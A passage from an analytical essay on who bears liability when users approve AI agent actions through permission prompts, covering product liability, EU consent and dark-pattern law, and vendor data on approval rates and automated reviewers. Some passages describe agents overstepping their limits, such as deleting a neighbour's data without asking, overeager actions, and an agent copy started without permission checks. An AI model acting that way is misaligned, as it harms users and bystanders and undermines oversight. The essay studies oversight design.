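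Many courts also apply a heeding presumption in favour of the injured person, which means they presume that the user would have heeded an adequate warning if the manufacturer had given one. Someone who approved the deletion of "temporary Microsoft Office files" might therefore not have to prove that she would have refused if the prompt had mentioned her photographs. The provider could try to rebut the presumption by using its log to show that she had approved 50 earlier, clear prompts within a second each, and arguing that a clearer prompt might not have changed her answer this time.

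Under the *learned intermediary rule*, drug manufacturers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. The rule relies on the doctor's training, knowledge of the patient and independent judgement. A provider might argue that Davidov was a similar intermediary for his wife, since he could have asked her which folders mattered. But he was relying on the agent to work out which files were temporary, whereas a doctor is supposed to know more about the drug than the patient does. Most courts also confine the rule to prescription drugs and medical devices.

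A related rule lets suppliers rely on a knowledgeable business customer to pass warnings on to its workers. This rule would fit better where a company's IT department sets an agent's permissions than where a couple shares a computer.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) is much less favourable to a manufacturer that relies on warnings. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a danger out of a product, a warning that leaves much of the danger in place is not a substitute for the safer design. It notes that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow a warning. For an agent, a safer design might keep deleted files for 30 days, confine the agent to one folder or add automated review.

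In Anthropic's coding study, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while testers refused 13.6%. A claimant could cite this as an unusually direct comparison of two designs, but would still have to show that automated review would have prevented the loss. That could be difficult if the user had asked the agent to delete files, because most of the automated reviewer's errors are about what the user authorised.

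The provider's best reply is that a prompt is part of the product's design as well as a warning. A label on a ladder can't stop anyone from climbing it, but a prompt stops the agent from running a command until the user approves, like the safety catch on a tool. This seems right, but a safety catch that users usually release without noticing is a poor one, so the provider would still need evidence that its prompts stop a reasonable share of harmful actions.

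Not all states have adopted the Third Restatement's approach to design defects. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, from a torts casebook, includes a case in which a trial court rejected Ford's proposed jury instructions because Nevada had not adopted it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known recent case about warnings and an inattentive user is a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

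Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the collision and that its warnings were adequate. The owner's manual contained warnings, and Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports that when drivers activated Autopilot, on-screen messages told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to override the system.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two lesser claims but sent the design defect and failure to warn claims to trial, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, which is written from the defence side. The driver, McGee, had admitted that he wasn't driving safely. Bloom held that this didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The warning claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding the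 risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. Bloom also held that a jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it wasn't designed for, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot where the crash happened, braked for hazards outside its lane, and used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention. The camera argument is the closest to the dispute about agent prompts, because it implies that a manufacturer should design for inattention instead of only warning against it.

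In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who was not a defendant, 67% responsible. Tesla's share of the total loss of about $129 million was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

The warnings didn't protect Tesla from liability, but the person who was supposed to be supervising still received most of the blame. If McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla, the same division of fault would have let him recover a third of his loss under comparative fault without a threshold, and nothing in a state with a 50% bar. Users who lose their own files after approving a command are in a position like McGee's, while Davidov's wife is more like the people McGee's car hit.

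The verdict may not stand. Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

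In its brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It notes that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that a car designed to brake for hazards outside its lane might also brake for hazards that don't exist. It also argues that the danger of distracted driving is too obvious to need a warning.

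An agent's provider could make the first of these arguments if few competitors had automated review when the loss occurred, since Florida judges a design by the state of knowledge when the manufacturer made the product. It could also point out that automated review sometimes blocks actions the user wants. The argument about obvious dangers is weaker for agents, because many users can't tell what a script will delete, while everyone knows why drivers should watch the road.

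The case also differs from a dispute over an approval prompt because McGee never approved the manoeuvre that caused the crash. Tesla's messages were general reminders, more like the dialog that Claude Code shows before a user turns off nearly all permission prompts. A jury might assign more than 67% of the fault to someone who had seen a clear description of the harmful action and clicked "Yes".

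### The European Union's new directive

Warnings will be a weaker defence in the European Union under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, closing a gap that left products launched on that day outside both the old and the new rules. Member states must adopt the directive into national law, and Michot and Kristensen (2026) warn in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* that national differences may persist despite the aim of harmonising the rules.

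The directive treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. Injured people have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect.

Under recital 31 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". The recital also counts some misuse as foreseeable use, such as when someone operating machinery loses concentration. Recitals are part of a directive's explanatory introduction and guide courts in interpreting the law, but they aren't binding. However, article 7 requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective.

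An agent looks vulnerable under this standard if it is safe only when the user reads the two-hundredth prompt of the day as carefully as the first. But the provider could point to the word "otherwise" and argue that an agent may not be defective to begin with if clear, infrequent prompts make it reasonably safe. How the provider describes its prompts could matter too, because a product's presentation affects what people are entitled to expect. Anthropic's statement that asking first "keeps users safe" might raise those expectations.

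The articles on fault and contracts limit what a click can do:

- **Other people's mistakes.** Under article 13(1), an act or omission by a third party doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a defective agent destroys a woman's photographs after her husband approves the command, she can claim the whole loss from the provider. The provider may then be able to seek a contribution from him under national law.
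- **The injured person's own fault.** Article 13(2) lets courts reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A user who approved the loss of their own files could therefore recover less, or nothing.
- **Contracts.** Under article 15, a contract can't exclude or limit liability to the injured person. The liability caps in providers' terms would therefore have no effect on a claim under the directive.

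The husband's approval might still help the provider show that the agent wasn't defective. But if a court finds a defect, his approval can't reduce what his wife receives from the provider. In US states where defendants pay only their own shares of the damages, his share of the fault would reduce her claim against the provider.

A provider's record of the user's approval click is also less useful as a defence when the user can obtain the provider's other records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and if the provider fails to comply, the court presumes the product is defective. A user could ask for data on how quickly people answer prompts and on whether the provider had tested designs that prevented more harm.

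These rights cover fewer agent mistakes than the broad definition of a product might suggest. Assuming that the agent was defective, the directive would treat common losses as follows:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent controlling a home's heating lets the pipes freeze and burst | Yes, as damage to property |
| An agent permanently deletes personal photographs | Yes for material losses such as recovery costs; distress depends on national law |
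| An agent deletes photographs that the user restores free of charge from a backup | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| An agent deletes a company's code or customer records | No, because only natural persons can claim and professional data is excluded |
| An agent deletes files that someone uses for both work and private life | No |
| An agent buys ten lamps instead of one | No, because the loss is purely financial |
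| An agent sends private messages to the wrong person | No, though data protection law may apply |

The rule on mixed use is stricter for data than for physical property. A freelancer can claim for a laptop used both for work and at home, but not for files used for both. The European Union says it wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The exclusion probably leaves much of the harm that coding agents cause outside the directive. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may matter for agents such as OpenClaw.

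Davidov's case is near the limit of what the directive covers, even though it involved family photographs. If the same thing happened in the EU with a newly released agent, his wife would have little or no material loss because she could restore the pictures from iCloud. Michot and Kristensen give the distress of losing irreplaceable family photographs as an example of a loss that each member state can choose whether to recognise.

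### Whether published evidence makes inattention foreseeable

Anthropic acknowledges "approval fatigue", and the testers in its coding study approved most of the dangerous commands. A claimant could cite this evidence to argue that inattention was foreseeable and that a safe design should have accounted for it.

The argument is strong. A manufacturer that has measured careless approval can hardly say that it "reasonably assumed" users would read every prompt. In Europe, its own published research could also defeat the article 11 defence for defects that were impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The exception in article 11(2) for software that the manufacturer controls applies to a different defence, for defects that arose after the product reached the market, although Product Law Perspective writes that the undiscoverable-defect defence is unavailable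 for such software.

The provider has several replies. Users' high overall approval rate doesn't mean they are inattentive, because most of the actions they approve are ones they want. The coding study is better evidence, but its testers had nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic published that study in August 2026, so it isn't evidence of what the company knew when Davidov lost his photographs in February. Finally, a product isn't defective just because its manufacturer can foresee careless use, which is why knife manufacturers aren't expected to sell blunt knives even though they know people cut themselves.

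If honest research makes a company easier to sue, other companies may decide not to measure how people answer prompts. For a similar reason, US federal courts generally don't admit a safety improvement made after an injury as proof that the earlier design was defective. Under article 7(3) of the directive, a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists, so a claimant couldn't win just by showing that Anthropic later made automated review the default.

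But the evidence seems strong enough to establish that some inattention is foreseeable. A court wouldn't need Anthropic's study for that, since researchers documented habituation to software prompts long before anyone sold AI agents. Requiring courts to ignore a company's published research would also do little to encourage research if claimants could make the same point with older studies of cookie banners and browser warnings. It is harder to decide whether the provider could reasonably have done more about the inattention, because that depends on the action. Approving a file edit without reading the prompt carries little risk if the user can easily undo the edit, while an irreversible deletion might call for a backup even if most people read the prompt.

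Evidence that users approve nearly every prompt can help the provider against a failure-to-warn claim, because the provider can argue that a clearer prompt wouldn't have changed the user's answer. But a persuasive argument that the user would have ignored any warning also makes it harder for the provider to defend a design that depended on one. A claimant who relies on reflexive approval would therefore do better to argue that the design was defective than that the wording was inadequate.

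A jury can find a user at fault for a careless click even if the provider should have expected it. In *Benavides*, the jury held both Tesla and the distracted driver responsible.

### How people divide blame

Juries decide many of these percentages in the US, so how ordinary people think about AI and fault affects what a claim is worth. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment in which 199 US adults acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. After learning that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

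Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI in at least one. Together they had made 97 judgments that blamed the AI, and in 71 of those (73%) some of the AI's share of the blame later moved to the victim, the user or both.

The 73% figure rests on the assumption that the company should take on all the fault originally assigned to the AI, so it would include anyone who simply increased everyone else's share in proportion. Compared with a proportional increase, the new answers moved extra blame to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). This is a more cautious measure of bias against them, but it may still include some people who simply changed their minds, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still included.

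In one of the study's cases, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with a neighbour. The agent deletes the neighbour's business data without asking for approval. No participant saw a version in which the owner approved the deletion, so the study doesn't show whether clicking to approve shifts blame.

The comments do suggest that some people care that the AI didn't ask first. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to the AI because it deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Another raised the company's share after noting that it hadn't prevented the AI from deleting data without asking. But the materials may have encouraged such answers by stating that the company could easily have added a request for consent.

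The neighbour had also ignored two emails recommending backups. After participants could no longer blame the AI, they assigned him 41% of the fault on average. This fits the idea that people blame those who ignore good advice, although he had also set up the shared server badly, and the study didn't vary the emails.

Participants seldom changed their findings to protect a victim from a legal threshold. When they learned about a rule such as the 50% bar, they moved their finding across the threshold in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among people who hadn't learned about it. If real juries behave the same way, few will reduce a user's fault from 55% to 49% just so she can recover some damages.

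In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when they supervise an automated system. The 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. Depending on the group, the software made six, four, two or only one of the actions on the screen selectable. The drone always crashed in the final round so that everyone experienced a failure.

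People with only one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from one another. The number of options didn't change how responsible participants considered the system's developer.

The group with one option comes closest to an approval prompt, because its members could only take the action or reject it. They rejected it just 22 times in about 700 decisions. But the drone in the study by Faas and colleagues was already in trouble and rejecting the action couldn't save it, whereas an agent's user can usually prevent harm by refusing. The software's recommendations had also been correct in every earlier round. The study measured how responsible people considered themselves, which may differ from what a jury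 would decide.

If the result carries over, users who see only "Allow" and "Deny" may feel less responsible than a court would hold them. Researchers could measure both judgments by having one group answer a prompt and another group, acting as jurors, read the resulting log. In the shared server case, they could randomly vary whether the agent asked for approval and whether the prompt mentioned the neighbour's data, then compare how much fault the jurors assigned to the user.

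## When interface design makes consent invalid

In contract law and product liability, a click can count against a user who never read the prompt. Under privacy law, however, a click may not count as consent if the company designed the request badly. Laws against *dark patterns*, interface designs that steer or trick people into choices they would not otherwise make, apply a similar idea to purchases. These laws could stop a provider from relying on some approvals, but few cover a prompt to delete a folder.

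### What counts as consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets four conditions for valid consent to the use of personal data. Suppose an agent that is planning a trip asks to read the user's bank transactions. Her consent must be

- *freely given*, so she can refuse without suffering for it,
- *specific*, so it covers a stated purpose such as checking her travel budget,
- *informed*, so she has been told at least who will use the data and why, and
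- *unambiguous*, so she does something that clearly signals agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box alone isn't enough.

The company must be able to prove that she consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

None of these conditions requires her to have read the prompt. Regulators mainly look at what the request displayed and which choices it offered, so a clear prompt with two equal buttons would probably pass even if she clicked without looking. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, acknowledged in its 2020 guidelines on consent that frequent requests cause "click fatigue" and people stop reading them. It expects companies to address this, but didn't say that fatigue alone makes consent invalid.

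Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. If a user asks an agent to summarise her email, the provider can usually argue that it has to read the email to perform its contract with her. A flaw in the confirmation prompt then doesn't make the reading unlawful. The provider has a weaker case when the agent reads data it doesn't need for the task, such as her bank transactions when she asked it to book a ride to the airport.

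The ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners, might apply more broadly. It requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, even if the information isn't personal, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. An agent that opens files unrelated to its task could arguably breach this rule, though regulators don't seem to have applied it to agents yet.

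California's privacy law sets the same four conditions and adds that agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent. State regulations don't allow refusing to take longer or be harder than agreeing. In March 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,500 to settle a case with the state's privacy agency, partly because its cookie tool required two steps to refuse cookies and one to accept them.

In California, a company's interface may be a dark pattern if the company knows it impairs users' choices and doesn't fix it, even if the company didn't intend that effect. A provider that has measured how people answer its prompts could therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never checked, as in product liability. But the law requires consent only for certain uses of personal information, such as selling a child's data or using data for a purpose the person wouldn't reasonably expect.

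### Amazon Prime

In the largest US case about dark patterns, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023 for enrolling people in Prime subscriptions without their consent. According to the complaint, shoppers at the checkout saw a prominent button for free delivery that also enrolled them in Prime, while the link to decline was harder to find. The cancellation process, which Amazon's staff called "Iliad" after Homer's long poem, took at least six clicks across four pages.

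The FTC relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms before collecting billing details, to obtain "express informed consent" and to offer a simple way to cancel. In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure rule. Amazon settled a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, and to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime.

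A settlement isn't a precedent, and no court decided whether the design had made customers' consent invalid. But Amazon still paid, even though it presumably had a record of a click for most of these enrolments.

The subscription law wouldn't apply to a one-off order of lamps or to a deleted folder, but the FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices in general. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A vague deletion prompt might meet that test, whereas a clear one would help the provider, because the user could have avoided the harm by refusing. But the FTC has found it harder to recover money under this general ban since a 2021 Supreme Court decision.

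### The Digital Services Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, but it applies to few agent prompts. It covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which publish content for their users. A coding agent that works on private files isn't a platform. The article also excludes practices covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A marketplace's purchase prompt would usually fall under the directive.

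The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would close much of this gap. It would replace the directive with a regulation and extend a similar ban to every trader with an online interface. The proposal's blacklist of ten practices includes repeatedly trying to make people reverse their decisions and deliberately making it complicated to refuse, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. It also includes pre-ticked extras, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

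None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. That text would apply 12 months after it enters into force. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) cite a timetable under which the Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

Article 26 of the proposal covers agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria such as a price limit, or none, and could change that choice at any time. The agent would have to show them the key information about a contract before they confirm it. Financial services are exempt.

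The middle option resembles the standing rules that blocked the least overreach in Yan's experiment. But a price limit should work better than Yan's broad categories, because software can check a price against the limit without guessing what the user meant.

If the agent's provider gets paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had turned confirmations off. An agent that earns a commission from the lamp store would have to ask before buying the lamps, while one funded by subscriptions could buy them on its own.

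### Six features of prompts

Whether a law applies depends first on what the prompt asks about. The table compares three prompts for an ordinary consumer:

| | "Read your bank transactions?" | "Buy 10 lamps for $400?" | "Delete this folder?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR consent rules** | Yes, if the provider relies on consent | Only for the personal data involved | Rarely |
| **California's consent rules** | Only for uses that require consent | Only for uses that require consent | Very unlikely |
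| **Digital Services Act, Article 25** | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| **FTC's general ban** | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if the harm is substantial or the prompt misleads |
| **Digital Fairness Act (proposed)** | Possibly, where other EU laws don't take precedence | Yes | Doubtful |

The last cell is doubtful because the proposal concerns commercial practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A lawyer could argue that someone who approves a deletion to keep the agent working is making such a decision. That argument seems weak, and it wouldn't help programmers who use an agent at work, because they aren't consumers.

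A prominent approve button beside a hidden refusal is the easiest feature to challenge. It would fail California's symmetry rule and probably invalidate consent under the GDPR. For purchases, the FTC could cite its case against Amazon, and the proposed EU blacklist covers complicated refusals. If the same buttons appear under a shell command, only the FTC's general ban offers a realistic basis for a challenge, and the FTC would have to show substantial harm or deception.

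Laws differ on whether users can choose *"don't ask again"*. Under the GDPR, an open-ended permission to read private data isn't specific. If users could grant it with one click but had to search the settings to revoke it, it would also break the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Payment law is more permissive. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that customers can put a merchant on a list of trusted beneficiaries so that later payments need no further authentication. The Digital Fairness Act would also let consumers skip most confirmations. These laws barely address a standing permission to run a shell command such as `sed -i`.

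*Bundling several actions in one click* can also invalidate consent to the use of personal data. If an agent asks in a single prompt to read a user's email and share it with advertisers, she can't allow the first without the second, so her consent is probably neither specific nor freely given. For purchases, EU law entitles consumers to a refund of extras that a seller added through a pre-ticked box. But a user who approves `make` and unknowingly runs ten other commands can't rely on either rule.

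Asking again after a refusal can wear people down until they agree, and regulators treat this as a reason to doubt that consent was freely given. The proposed blacklist would ban the practice outright in commercial dealings. Agents complicate the matter because a model may retry for reasons unrelated to persuasion. If a user refuses one command and the agent proposes another with the same effect, it's unclear whether the provider has asked her to reverse her decision or asked a new question, though she may see little difference between the two.

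A *vague description* means that consent to the use of personal data isn't informed. It may also violate the FTC's general ban on deception, which doesn't require an intent to mislead. This is the best argument for someone in Davidov's position, who saw a request about temporary Office files. But a model wrote that description for a single occasion, and the FTC would be more likely to act if the agent regularly misdescribed what it was about to delete.

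Finally, *approval may be the only way to continue*. Under the GDPR, this makes consent suspect when a company demands data it doesn't need for the service. Most agent prompts, though, are meant to block an action until the user approves it, and a user who refuses to buy ten lamps loses only that purchase. It would be different if refusing one deletion ended the session and destroyed an hour of unsaved work, or if the agent wouldn't delete a single file without permission to delete anything in the folder.

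### When a person's click isn't meaningful involvement

Some rules protect people who are affected by a decision but never see a prompt. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If an employer's agent ranks job applicants and a recruiter approves each rejection, her click doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. European regulators have warned companies against "fabricating human involvement", and they expect the reviewer to consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A log of 400 approvals at three seconds each could help the applicants more than the employer, because it would suggest that the recruiter hadn't considered the data.

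In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A company therefore can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision.

The UK replaced Article 22 with new rules in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify what that means. The Act also lets companies automate more decisions, as long as they inform people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. British law therefore has a clearer test for rubber-stamping than before, but the consequences of failing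 it are often milder.

Freshfields (2026), a law firm, applies the distinction to agents that make payments. Some agents ask the customer to check and confirm each payment. Others spend from a capped budget without asking, and the rules on automated decisions may apply to them. Those rules are awkward to apply when the person who clicks is also the person affected. The customer would have to argue that her own involvement in the purchase wasn't meaningful, whereas a rejected job applicant would be arguing this about the recruiter's involvement.

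Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how oversight is designed rather than individual decisions. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. Employers and other organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

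Awareness may not help much, since people who know they skim prompts still skim them. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch. An amendment in July 2026 postponed its duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most coding and shopping agents aren't high-risk, so the article doesn't cover them.

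### Invalid consent and who pays

If a user's consent is invalid, the provider can't use it as permission. It doesn't follow that the provider owes her money.

The GDPR comes closest to linking invalid consent to compensation for harm. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for material loss or distress caused by a violation of the regulation, though the Court of Justice has held that a violation without damage isn't enough. A user whose agent sent her private messages to a stranger without valid consent might recover something for her distress, which the EU's product liability rules largely leave out. In California, individuals can't sue under the privacy law just because a company obtained their consent through a dark pattern, and any fines go to the state. The FTC won refunds for Amazon's customers, who can't bring their own claims under the FTC Act.

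Invalid consent does shift the loss when it cancels a debt. Under EU consumer law, the button that completes an online order must make clear that the customer is agreeing to pay. If it doesn't, she isn't bound by the order. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says it remains unresolved whether an agent can acknowledge the obligation to pay on her behalf. It adds that existing rules give little guidance on how the consumer, the provider and the seller should share the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

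Deleted files are the clearest example of the gap between invalid consent and liability. If a court disregarded Davidov's approval, the provider could no longer argue that he had agreed to lose the photographs. But he would still have to prove that the agent was defective or the provider careless. The provider could also still argue that he should have read the prompt, because fault depends on how someone behaved, not on whether they validly consented.

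A court may also attribute an agent's action to the user even if the user never clicked to approve it. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500 reports that the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under a federal computer crime law.

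### Would stricter rules produce more prompts?

A company that must obtain separate, specific consent for each use of data may ask more often, which could make things worse. If fatigue explains why Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands after 50 prompts, a rule that pushed sessions past that point would have to make the later prompts more than three times as effective to offset the fatigue.

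Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that the Digital Fairness Act's off switches for addictive features will repeat the history of cookie banners. Her argument, which also applies to agents, is that companies turn a legal choice into a series of irritating controls, and users' frustration then becomes an argument for weakening the law. She would rather ban more of the harmful designs than ask people to protect themselves.

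The proposed rule on conflicts of interest carries this risk. Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month and earns a commission on 30 of them. It would have to interrupt the user 30 times to disclose the commissions, even if she had asked it never to interrupt her, and after a few weeks she would probably approve the disclosures unread. The seller could then point out that she knew about the commission. But the interruptions would make the agent less convenient than a rival that takes no commissions. If customers switched, or the provider gave up commissions to keep them, the rule would reduce biased purchases even if no user ever refused one.

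A provider can comply with stricter consent rules by adding prompts, but also by collecting less data or limiting the agent to files that the task requires. Its choice will depend largely on what the law accepts. If a disclosure and a click are enough, as they seem to be for commissions, providers have good reason to add clicks. But an employer that has to show its recruiter was meaningfully involved gains little from having her click 400 times, and might do better to give her 20 doubtful cases and the time to read them.

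## Signs of rubber-stamping in usage logs

A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, compared with 100% for someone who approves everything unread. This matters because an employer that must show its recruiter's reviews are meaningful, or a provider that wants to know whether its prompts prevent harm, will probably look at the approval rate first.

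### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate doesn't show what share of harmful actions people stop. Suppose people answer 10,000 prompts, 10 of them for harmful actions, and refuse 300. Their approval rate is 97% whether those refusals include all 10 harmful actions or none. If people refused at random, we would expect them to stop 0.3 harmful actions on average.

An approval rate limits the catch rate only when harmful actions are more common than refusals:

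> highest possible catch rate = share of prompts refused ÷ share of prompts that are harmful

If 10% of the prompts had been for harmful actions, people who refused 3% of prompts could have caught at most 30% of those actions. We need to know roughly how many prompts were for harmful actions to calculate this limit, and we also need to know which prompts people refused to find the share they actually caught.

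An approval rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, which would look like rubber-stamping in a person. Yet it rejected 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. The rejection rate is informative because the testers already knew which actions were dangerous, as they would in a seeded test of human users.

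### What the vendors have published

Anthropic has published the most data on how people answer an agent's prompts. The figures on experience below come from its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates the switch to automated review by default. A turn is the work an agent does from a user's message until it stops.

| Claude Code users | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved, first published figure | 93% |
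| Permission prompts approved, August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks bypassed | 25% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | about 20% |
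| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with 750 sessions | over 40% |
| Turns interrupted, users with about 10 sessions | 5% |
| Turns interrupted, more experienced users | about 9% |

Refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become more careless, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

Anthropic treats the contrast between prompts and plans as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The contrast does show that users don't accept everything Claude proposes. But users may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, and once they have approved a plan, they have reason to expect the commands that carry it out. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reasons were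 that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%) and that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. The first two problems become visible in a plan, so we should expect people to reject plans more often than commands even if they read both.

The approval rate counts only prompts that appear, so it leaves out the people who dislike prompts the most and turn them off. It also leaves out the many commands that run without a prompt after someone clicks "don't ask again".

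According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic interprets the figures on experience as a change of method, with new users approving each action and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Turns without prompts may also run longer, which would raise the number of interruptions per turn even if users were no more vigilant. Users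 also can't interrupt in time to prevent a deletion that takes a second.

Other vendors have published more about their automated reviewers than about people. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have prompted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer rejected seven of these, after which Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex without permission checks.

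Gomes and McPeak of Cursor report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Neither company gives the share of prompts that people approve.

These block rates give a rough estimate of the share of prompts that users should refuse. By refusing 3% of prompts, Claude Code's users could have caught every harmful action if that share is 1%, as at OpenAI, but at most 75% of them if it is 4%, as at Cursor. The comparison is loose because the prompts cover different actions in each product and the reviewers sometimes block harmless ones.

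### Seven signals

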